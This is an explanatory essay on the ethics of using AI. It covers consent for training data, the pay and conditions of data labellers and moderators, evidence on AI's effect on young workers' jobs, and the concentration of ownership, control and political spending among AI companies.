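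Opt-outs give authors limited protection. An author has to know that the choice exists and make it before the developer collects the work, and opting out later doesn't remove what a model has already learned from a book. The European rule on text and data mining allows developers to mine work unless its owner objects, which falls well short of the free and informed agreement that the three Cs require. For an illustrator who does object, an opt-out is still better than no choice.

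Licences do the most to answer the objection, and they would satisfy Goetze's requirement of consent if the artists themselves agreed. They wouldn't remove Chhabria's worry about the market, because a company that had licensed all its training data could still sell huge numbers of cheap spy novels.

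## Are the people who label and filter AI training data exploited?

AI companies pay people, usually through contractors, to sort data, write examples and grade answers. Critics call this work exploitative. Some of it is, by any ordinary meaning of the word, but pay now ranges from about a dollar an hour for some workers in Kenya to $400 an hour for some lawyers.

### What data workers do, and for whom

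A model that has only learned to predict text from books and websites isn't much use as an assistant. Data workers help to make it one, and they do several kinds of work:

- Labelling: marking what a picture, recording or text contains, so that a model can learn to recognise it.
- Screening: going through violent and sexual material, to remove it from the training data or to teach a filter to catch it.
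- Writing examples: composing good answers to sample requests, for the model to imitate.
- Rating: choosing the better of two answers, so that further training steers the model towards what people prefer.

Some also try to provoke a model into harmful answers, so that the developer can correct it.

The work can be grim or just strange. Before a model can write an autopsy report, as Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) explains, somebody has to sort and annotate the images it learns from. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, tells of a labeller named Asia who went through pornographic videos frame by frame, eight hours a day for eight months. He had to guess which words a viewer anywhere in the world might search for. (Those tags seem to have been for a video site rather than a chatbot, and much data work has nothing to do with frontier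 models.)

AI companies rarely hire these workers directly. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic has said it uses several outside platforms to engage and manage the workers who rate and test Claude. The raters in Anthropic's early published research were all in the United States, and more than 70% had a university education, so it isn't safe to assume that every model depends mainly on cheap labour in Africa.

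Some contractors employ people in offices, such as Sama, which is based in San Francisco and employs data workers in Kenya. Others run websites where freelancers sign up for small tasks. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes workers who log in from home as independent "work providers". The client decides how long the contract lasts and what the work involves, according to *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026). A worker who wants better terms therefore has to complain to a contractor that may not be free to offer them.

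### Pay, contracts and harm

Many people know about this work from reports in 2023 about Kenyans who had worked on ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour. One of them, Richard Mathenge, told TIME that they were "dealing with serious trauma". In May 2023, he and 149 other African workers voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. In July, he and three former colleagues petitioned the Kenyan parliament to investigate how technology companies outsource such work.

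Newer evidence suggests that pay in Kenya has not improved much. Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025 for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). The most common pay range was $200 to $300 a month, reported by 42 workers, against a national average of $540. About half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone earning $250 a month for 50 hours a week would make about $1.15 an hour. Fifty-one workers said they had worked directly for OpenAI at some point and 24 for Google, though some may have counted work for a contractor.

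In the same survey, 89 people had seen graphic content in their work, 60 of them every day, and those who saw more of it did not earn more. The survey did not measure illness. Wilson and colleagues cite other studies that found high stress and symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder among content moderators, but most of that research concerns social media. How often AI data work makes people ill is still uncertain.

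A local workers' collective sent the questionnaire through its own messaging channel, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The contracts that Tighanimine and colleagues studied are harder to dismiss because they came from the employers. Five moderators from Kenya and Nigeria used European data protection law to demand their files from Sama and from Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company. Between November 2024 and March 2025, four of them obtained contracts or letters of appointment.

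Teleperformance hired one worker as a "customer representative" and said that the job was only translation. The job also included moderating content and training new staff, and it exposed the worker to potentially traumatic material. Another worker had a three-month contract. Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year, then for a week, then for three months. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of salary for meeting targets that the contracts didn't specify. Sama's secrecy agreement covered so much of the company's operations that it could stop workers from discussing their own hours and tasks, and it lasted for five years after they left.

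Four contracts are too few to show what is typical, and five of the seven researchers belong to the moderators' union. Much of this work was for social media platforms rather than AI developers. But Sama sells data labelling for AI as well as moderation, and other evaluators have criticised it too. Fairwork, a research project that scores employers on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, at first found that Sama met none of its standards. Sama made 24 changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but fell to 3 in the 2024/25 assessment.

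American workers are paid more but have similar complaints. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, lists low pay, unpaid training, time spent waiting for tasks and a lack of mental health protection. The workers also valued the flexibility.

Disputes with the companies have spread. Moderators sued Meta in Kenya over conditions at its contractors, and the case was still going on in February 2026. Scale AI, whose clients include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, is now accused of spying on the people who train AI for it, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026). The privacy group noyb filed five complaints under European law in October, alleging extensive tracking, invasive biometric checks and ignored requests for personal data (Hetzscholdt, 2026). Kenya now has a Data Labelers Association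 alongside the moderators' union. In December 2026 a new initiative, Data Workers United, set out to connect such groups across countries (Dachwitz, *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, 2026).

### The shift towards experts

As models improve, developers need people who can tell whether a legal argument or a diagnosis is right. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for lawyers to train and grade models. One hour at that rate pays more than the most common monthly wage in the Kenyan survey.

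The advertised rate may be exceptional, but professionals do seem to earn a premium for AI work. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses records on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI work. In all four fields they earned more per hour than in their main jobs, although the size of the premium varied widely. However, micro1 has an interest in attracting recruits, and a high hourly rate doesn't guarantee many hours of work.

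So "sweatshop labour" is no longer an accurate description of AI data work as a whole. The shift does little for the Kenyan labeller, though, because recruiters aren't looking for workers like her. If developers replace simple labelling with expert judgement, she may lose a bad job without getting a better one.

### Can a job be exploitative if it beats the alternatives?

A Kenyan graduate who can label data for $250 a month or do casual work for $120 might take the labelling job and be glad to have it. Whether the company exploits her depends on how exploitation is defined.

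On one definition, exploiting somebody means gaining unfairly from their weakness. A garage that charges a driver stranded in a snowstorm ten times the usual price for a tow exploits the driver, even though the driver agrees and is better off than if nobody had come. So the graduate could be exploited despite her consent and her extra $130. She is clearly in a weak position, because jobs are scarce. Joan Kinyua, who organises data labellers in Kenya, says in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that almost all young Kenyans she knows of are well educated, speak good English and can use the technology, but there are no jobs. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% among people aged 15 to 34.

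It is harder to say what a fair wage would be. One test is what a worker would accept if she could turn the job down and still live decently, which is surely more than $250 a month. An AI company would also struggle to argue that it can't afford higher wages. Raising the pay of 10,000 workers from $250 a month to the national average of $540 would cost about $35 million a year, or roughly a third of 1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion a year, as Anthropic was at the start of 2026.

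Defenders have a serious reply, familiar from the philosophical debate about sweatshops. Hardly anyone blames a company that hires nobody in Kenya and so does the graduate no good, so it seems odd to blame the one that makes her $130 a month better off. The reply isn't decisive, because people have obligations to those they choose to deal with. Nobody has to adopt a child, yet a parent who adopts one and underfeeds it can't excuse this by pointing out that the orphanage was worse. An adult can bargain, unlike a child, so the company doesn't owe the graduate whatever she needs, but it does owe her more than leaving her slightly better off than if it had never hired her.

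On another definition, exploiting people means using them merely as a means. Anyone who hires a plumber uses the plumber as a means, but this is wrong only if they disregard the plumber's own purposes, or if the plumber couldn't have agreed to the terms because somebody hid them. By this standard, the graduate's low wage matters less than how much she knew. If the company told her plainly what the job involved and what it paid, she made her own choice, even though she had only poor options. The Teleperformance worker hired to translate did not get that choice, and doubling the pay would not have put that right.

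Secret scoring raises the same problem. The moderators whom Tighanimine and colleagues worked with never saw their evaluations or learned how their employers calculated them. *A Capability Approach to worker dignity under Algorithmic Management* describes research on how opaque software lets companies extract as much as possible from workers, and treats this as using them merely as means.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young defined exploitation more broadly, as a social pattern that steadily transfers the benefit of one group's effort to another. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies her definition to AI. It fits a chain of contractors well, since a worker can lose out without any one manager taking advantage of her. But it also fits most of the world economy, including coffee and clothing, so it can't by itself show that AI is worse than other things people buy.

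The graduate is therefore exploited under the first definition if she deserves a larger share of the gains, and under the second only if the company misled her or ignored her welfare. A moderator who isn't warned that the job involves violent content, and gets no extra pay for it, has a complaint under both definitions. The $400 lawyer normally has no complaint under either, because a lawyer with a good job can turn the work down.

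### Sticker, and Aylsworth and Castro, on Kant

The idea of a mere means comes from Immanuel Kant, whose Formula of Humanity forbids treating humanity, in oneself or anyone else, merely as a means. When philosophers first applied it to chatbots, they focused on the user. Aylsworth and Castro (2024) argue in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?* that students have a duty to develop their own humanity, meaning their capacity to set and pursue ends. Because writing a humanities essay is a good and unique opportunity to do this, they argue, students should write their own essays unless they have a good reason not to.

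They defend the duty by arguing that nobody can consistently deny the value of this capacity, because anyone who gives reasons against it uses the capacity to weigh ends and so endorses it.

Sticker (2026), in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, thinks this argument confuses theoretical reasoning with choosing what to do with one's life. Someone who debates whether humanity has value is doing only the first, so the argument shows at most that reasoning is indispensable. He also thinks it proves too much. If passing up one essay breaches a duty, passing up a whole humanities degree should be a worse breach, but nobody thinks a medical student has done wrong.

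Sticker would rather use the formula to ask how AI affects other people. He treats sweatshop conditions as a paradigm case of using workers as mere means, and cites reports of Kenyan and Nigerian workers who dealt with traumatic material for as little as $1.50 an hour. A person who uses the resulting model doesn't directly treat those workers as mere means, but may benefit from someone else having done so. Sticker thinks this may give the user a moral reason, or even a duty, to avoid certain models or uses. He acknowledges that Kantians still need to explain when such a user shares responsibility.

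Sticker adds that being a means can also be good for a person. Useful paid work, on terms the worker has chosen, brings independence and self-respect, and he gives the example of asylum seekers in Britain, who suffer from having no right to work. He makes this point mainly about writers who may lose work to models trained on their books, but it also applies to data workers, though he doesn't pursue this. If the terms of their job are what wrongs them, the remedy is to improve those terms. A boycott that ended the job would take away something Kantians have reason to value.

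In *Using AI, Using Humanity* (2026), Aylsworth and Castro defend their argument against both of Sticker's objections and against his proposal to focus on how others are treated instead of the student's duty to herself. Their first paper already contains the start of an answer. It defines humanity partly as the capacity to judge which ends matter, which narrows the gap between reasoning and self-government that Sticker objects to. Their condition about having a good reason not to take an opportunity also seems to cover the medical student, who has an excellent reason, so Sticker's objection about the degree is the weaker of the two.

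There is less to disagree about on the third point. Kant's formula covers both oneself and others, and Sticker accepts that students may have duties to themselves. But duties to others, which he focuses on, matter far more to the objection to AI companies. A student's duty to themselves would apply just as much to a chatbot whose makers had paid every worker well, and it would give no reason to avoid using a chatbot to book a train.

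### Does refusing help the workers?

If enough people gave up chatbots for AI companies to cut their spending on data, the contractors would lose orders and the graduate would go back to $120 a month. Tighanimine and colleagues report that this work has disappeared suddenly before, when Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them. A successful boycott might leave a moderator better off if her job was damaging her health, but many other workers would lose income.

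That is a good objection to refusing to use AI for the workers' sake, but it doesn't show that using AI is a kindness to them. The same reasoning would justify buying from any sweatshop. The argument also overstates how much a subscriber helps a labeller, since none of the monthly fee goes directly to her and companies buy data mainly to build the next model. Running a local model changes little, because people labelled data and rated answers for open-weight models too.

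Some users live in poorer countries too. The Pulitzer Center cites a survey in which 42.1% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the past month, the highest share in the world.

The workers' organisations are mostly asking for pressure on the companies. Kinyua recommends naming the companies: "If it's ChatGPT, name them." She says that companies fear bad publicity more than the law, and that Meta argued nobody could sue it in Kenya because it isn't registered there. Sama changed its policies after Fairwork assessed it, which gives her some support, though its later score suggests that improvements need continued scrutiny. Naming only the contractor is less useful because, as Tighanimine and colleagues note, outsourcing firms don't face the same pressure over their reputations as the technology companies that hire them.

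Others put the responsibility on companies and governments. The Cairo Review's *AI’s Dark Secrets* (2026) calls on multinational companies to protect data workers and be accountable for their wellbeing. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (2026) accepts that the industry exploits people but argues that resistance by individual researchers isn't enough, and that the remedy has to include regulation and ethical alternatives to the big companies. Refusing to use the models could still add to the pressure if people said what they wanted, such as published wages or a ban on secrecy about working conditions. Otherwise, a company can't tell from its figures why a customer cancelled.

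## Does using AI take away other people's work?

Some people may lose income because of AI models, and critics say users contribute to that loss in two ways. The first is direct replacement, as when a shop owner has a chatbot translate a brochure instead of hiring the translator who did the last one. The second is general adoption. Using a chatbot to tidy up an email replaces nobody, but if millions of people and firms use the models, employers may need fewer writers, programmers and office staff.

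The first claim depends on what one person would otherwise have done. The second concerns the labour market, and economists have tested it.

### Fewer beginners in exposed jobs

Much of the debate is about *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) of Stanford University, who first published it in August 2025 and updated it a year later. They use payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up, and divide them into fifths.

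| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

The number of young workers in jobs exposed to AI is at 89% of its 2022 level. That is 19% below the 110% it would have reached if it had kept pace with the number of other workers their age. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

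This shortfall arose because employers hired fewer beginners. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell after 2022. Base pay hardly changed, though the records omit bonuses and shares. Employment fell most in occupations where people tend to have Claude do tasks for them, and held steady or rose where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that models replace the textbook knowledge a new graduate brings, and add to the value of what older workers have learned on the job.

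The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in ADP's records. But ADP's clients include too many large firms to represent the whole economy. In a large government survey, the gap was only 2 points, and the true figure could have been zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms, and disagree mainly about education, health and public administration.

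Government records of employers and their staff do show a substantial fall in young people's employment. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compares combinations of industry and state, and finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the fifth most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. It held steady in less exposed industries. Graduates seem to be taking worse jobs as a result. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) reports that employment among new graduates with the most exposed degrees was at first 5 percentage points lower and their earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. So pay in exposed jobs can stay the same while people who fail to get those jobs earn less elsewhere.

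Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey in which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon asked 1,250 American workers in summer 2026 whether this had happened to them since 2023. About 3% said yes, while 9% credited AI with a promotion. The low rate of reported losses is what one would expect if AI reduces hiring instead of causing layoffs, because people can't report losing a job that was never advertised.

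### Studies that find little effect

The best evidence against blaming AI for lost work comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations exposed to AI at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT arrived. They found no effects on pay or hours, even among people who used chatbots every day, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than in others.

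France shows a similar mismatch. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

These results make it harder to attribute the whole decline to AI. But the Danish records end in December 2024, when most people still used models as chatbots rather than agents. Comparing workplaces that have and haven't adopted AI also misses any loss that affects both, such as when an employer that hasn't adopted AI stops hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon.

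Unemployment figures also look reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in summer 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. But these figures don't count graduates who settled for other work, such as someone who wanted to be a programmer and works in a café.

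Studies of the whole workforce have trouble detecting job losses as small as those AI may have caused so far. In 2025, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reported that the American mix of jobs had stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) explains why such findings could miss a small loss. Employed Americans spend 4 to 6% of their working hours using generative AI and report that it saves them 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into lost employment, total employment would be only about 2% lower, and the national survey data are too imprecise to rule that out.

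A severe job loss among beginners falls well within that margin. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and in 2022 just over half of them were in the exposed jobs. Their shortfall is about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

### AI, interest rates or an excuse?

The US central bank began raising interest rates steeply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet show that job adverts in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked that spring. Almost half of the decline in software and customer service jobs had happened by June 2023, and they doubt that firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot by then. They also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If a profession neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by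 a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, while every other age group stays the same size. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but readers can check this arithmetic themselves.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found the same timing in unemployment insurance claims. Claims from exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Once they allowed for interest rates, exposure to AI explained almost nothing more. These claims come from people who have lost a job, so they are weak evidence about people who were never hired. But Frank and colleagues also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that 2021 graduates were already entering exposed jobs at a lower rate before ChatGPT's release.

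Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered the argument about interest rates in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate, though the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. The gap also kept widening after rates began to fall. When they compare jobs within the same firm, the decline becomes statistically detectable only in 2024, by which time firms could buy business versions of these tools.

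Earlier overhiring also explains part of the fall. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points during the pandemic and has fallen by about 30 points since its peak in mid-2020. A correction for that overhiring would explain the first 13 points of the fall, which had happened by late 2022, but would not easily explain the other 17.

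The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed halves falls from 18 points to 9. Perhaps something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic or a shift to remote work that made beginners harder to train. Or perhaps AI hurts them because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Recessions have done similar damage. Meng and Chen's *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes comparisons with 2001 and 2008–2009, when young workers in the same kinds of job fell behind in much the same way.

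Employers' explanations for job cuts don't settle whether AI caused them. "AI washing" means blaming AI for cuts that a company makes to save money, undo overhiring or recover from poor results. Saying that AI lets the company do more with fewer people sounds better to investors than admitting to having hired too many. But an employer that fears bad publicity may not mention AI even when it is the reason.

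Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably started the decline. AI probably explains some of why it has continued, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much.

Payroll records also don't cover freelancers, and many illustrators and translators work that way. A freelancer can lose half their commissions without showing up in those records as a lost job. *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) lists freelance-market data among the signs of pressure on entry-level professional work. Individual artists such as Greg Rutkowski report losing commissions, but individual accounts can't show how much work a whole trade has lost.

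### Is it wrong to choose the cheaper service?

Even if AI reduces demand for some people's work, it doesn't follow that its users do wrong. People who file their taxes with software instead of an accountant, or ask a friend to photograph their wedding, leave a professional poorer, but hardly anyone thinks they have wronged that professional. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who lose out in competition have no right to be spared the loss unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. A translator may hope to be hired for a shop's next brochure, but the shop owner doesn't owe her the job. Customers may also benefit if AI lets the shop publish its brochure in four languages, something it could never afford before.

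Critics reply that AI differs from ordinary competition in its reach and speed. A new translator in town takes some customers from the others, but a model can take customers from translators everywhere in the same year, so they can't escape it by moving. Most workers can finish their careers in a trade that declines over forty years, but have to start again in middle age if it collapses in five. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that past waves of technology, such as office computing, ultimately brought more jobs and higher real wages, but benefited some workers more than others.

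The scale and speed of the switch to AI make the harm greater and give governments good reason to pay for retraining or support people who lose their income. They matter less to what one customer owes, because no customer controls how many others switch or how fast.

The lack of compensation is a similar problem. A common defence of new technology is that the winners gain more than the losers lose, so they could compensate the losers and still be better off. But the shop owner keeps the $300, the AI developer's owners take the profit, and the translator gets nothing. That is unfair, but she would also have got nothing if the shop owner had found a cheaper human translator. A tax can spread the cost of compensation among everyone who gains, which a single customer can't do.

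The objection that bears most directly on the user is that the model learned from the people it replaces. Translators wrote many of the translations that models were trained on, mostly without anyone asking them, whereas accountants didn't unknowingly write the tax software. Mill's exception for unfair means might cover this, but it is the complaint about consent again, made more serious because the model now competes with the people whose work it learned from. If developers got permission, the complaint would disappear, but translators would still lose work. Someone who thinks the training was fair has little reason left to think that replacing a translator wrongs her.

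### A hobbyist and a publisher

A woman who runs a fantasy game for her friends wants portraits of the characters. She used to take pictures from the internet or do without, and would never have paid $200 for a drawing. If she generates the portraits with AI, no illustrator loses a commission, so the objection that AI replaces paid work doesn't apply to her.

The weak point is the claim that she would never have commissioned a drawing, which is convenient for her to believe. Suppose there was really a one-in-fifty chance that she would have paid an illustrator $200 for one. Her choice then costs illustrators $4 on average. If 100,000 players are like her, illustrators lose 2,000 commissions worth $400,000, which matters in a badly paid trade. Her own share of that loss is still very small, and she would have cost illustrators as much by deciding to spend the money on dice.

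A small publisher might pay the same illustrator $1,000 for each of ten covers a year. If it starts generating its covers with AI, she loses $10,000 a year that she would clearly have earned otherwise. But she would have lost just as much if the publisher had switched to photographs or plain lettering, and few people would call that wrong. Her loss gives the publisher a reason to hesitate, but it doesn't by itself make the decision wrong.

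The history between them matters more. She may have turned down other clients because she relied on this one, so the publisher owes her fair warning and payment for any work it has already agreed, whatever replaces her. If it uploads her old covers and asks for new ones in the same style, it goes on using her work after it has stopped paying for it, and it can't say that some distant company did the copying. In the publisher's defence, the savings might pay for two more books, which would give work to two authors. A large firm that adds the money to its profits doesn't have that defence.

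The payroll evidence points to a third case, in which nobody loses a contract. A bigger publisher finds that its three senior designers work faster with AI, and when the junior designer leaves, it doesn't advertise the post. The firm has broken no promise and no applicant has lost a job, but somebody who would have been hired misses out on the job and on the years of practice that seem to protect older designers. Each firm saves a salary by leaving others to train beginners, but if they all do this, they will eventually run short of senior designers.

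## Does using AI concentrate wealth and power?

When a publisher leaves a junior designer's job unfilled because AI covers the work, part of the salary it saves goes to an AI company. If many employers do the same, income moves from people who earn wages to people who own shares, and a few companies may become rich enough to get governments to serve their interests. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and they show where such money goes.

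### Where a customer's money goes

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from businesses that pay according to use, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. For every $100 of revenue, it spent about $15 on computing to answer customers' requests and about $60 on computing to develop future models. Much of the money soon goes to data centre owners, because Anthropic rents most of its computing.

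Amazon and Google profit from Anthropic in three ways. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it needs the computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 44% between January and September 2026. Finally, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. Together they had invested about $51 billion, and their stakes were worth about $308 billion at the November offer price.

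Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone in this market, so it earns money whichever developer is ahead. In November it also bought Anthropic shares, alongside Google, Microsoft and four other chip companies, in a $26 billion private sale. When suppliers invest in their customers, outsiders find it hard to tell how much of the demand for chips comes from people who use AI.

SpaceXAI, which runs the turbines at Southaven, also supplies Anthropic. People who object to those turbines therefore have a reason to look into Claude as well as Grok, though how far the objection applies to Claude depends largely on whether Anthropic's computing comes from that site.

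Little of this money is profit yet. The table compares Anthropic with OpenAI, which is still private and whose figures come mostly from leaks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the latest pace | $68 billion a year (third quarter, multiplied by four) | about $50 billion a year (end of November) |
| Operating loss in the third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Money available | $147 billion, including a credit line (September) | about $130 billion |
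| Largest known corporate owners | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% | Microsoft, about 27% in October 2025 |

The Anthropic results are from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's revenue and cash figures are from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, and its loss is from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Anthropic also reported a much larger net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026). Most of the adjustment comes from notes that lenders can exchange for shares, which cost the company more on paper as its value rises.

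For now, most of the new wealth is in the value of shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public, and by 4 December its shares were trading 45% higher.

Control is even more concentrated than ownership. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the seven founders, through a company they organised, hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic, but those shares give them hardly any say in what it does.

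When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit foundation that controls it received about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's stake. Later share sales have probably reduced both stakes.

### Why a few companies may stay ahead

The cost of developing a frontier model keeps most competitors out. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in six months, and it has committed to spend $895 billion in the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months. It pays significantly more for computing rented at short notice than for computing under multi-year contracts, so a newcomer without such contracts would pay more for the same chips, if it could get them at all.

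The companies that own the chips also sell rival models, such as Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in, and that they can see some of its prices. Lina Khan, who opened a government inquiry into these partnerships when she ran the US Federal Trade Commission, said they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators worried about.

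Data probably gives a smaller advantage, since most developers can collect the same public web pages. But a company with a billion users can learn what people ask and where its answers fail, which a newcomer can't. If courts made developers license every book, as many writers want, that could also help the leading companies, because one as rich as Anthropic could pay, while a university or a small firm might have to give up.

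How easily customers can leave also matters. Most of Anthropic's contracts let them cut their use or stop with little or no notice. The company is trying to move businesses onto multi-year deals that they can't cancel, which offer lower prices in return for a minimum spend. By June it had signed up about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than it earned in the second quarter alone. So contracts don't yet lock in business customers, though a firm that has built its software and habits around one model may find it expensive to switch.

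Faster AI research could make the leading developers' advantage much larger. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's central plan is to use its models to speed up the development of their successors, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If it works, whoever has the best model today will also have the best tool for building the next one.

### Signs that a lead can disappear

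OpenAI started this market with ChatGPT in 2022, but its position shows that a lead can weaken quickly. Forlini reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue barely moved between September and November 2026 and is about 20% below its internal target, partly because customers disliked GPT-6.2. Google's latest model is gaining users. OpenAI is also struggling to raise $20 billion, even after offering its shares at a lower price.

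Prices are falling as well. Anthropic says that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or roughly 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Open-weight models, which trail the best hosted ones by only months, also limit how much anyone can charge for a model that isn't clearly better. In December, Amazon released its first open model, Ergo.

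This competition makes a lasting monopoly by one developer look unlikely. It is less reassuring about concentration across the industry, because the companies overtaking OpenAI include Google, one of the richest in the world, and Anthropic, of which Google owns a large part. A customer who leaves ChatGPT for Claude or Gemini sends money to Google. Open-weight models do more to spread power, but at present large technology companies often pay to train those too.

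### What the companies spend on politics

Critics worry about concentrated wealth partly because its owners can use it to shape the rules. The leading developers have increased their lobbying quickly, though from a low base. According to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double its earlier spending, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in previous years. Meta spent the most of the big technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Anthropic spent about two cents of every $100 it earned on lobbying, so it could easily afford to spend much more.

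Election spending is far larger. Much of it goes through super PACs, American groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which hide their donors, before the November 2026 midterm elections. The donors include OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

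The largest network, Leading the Future, drew much of its money from OpenAI's leadership and investors. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The clearest example of a target is Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI regulation bill and ran for Congress. The Intercept's analysis of campaign records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. He lost in June. The analysis also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

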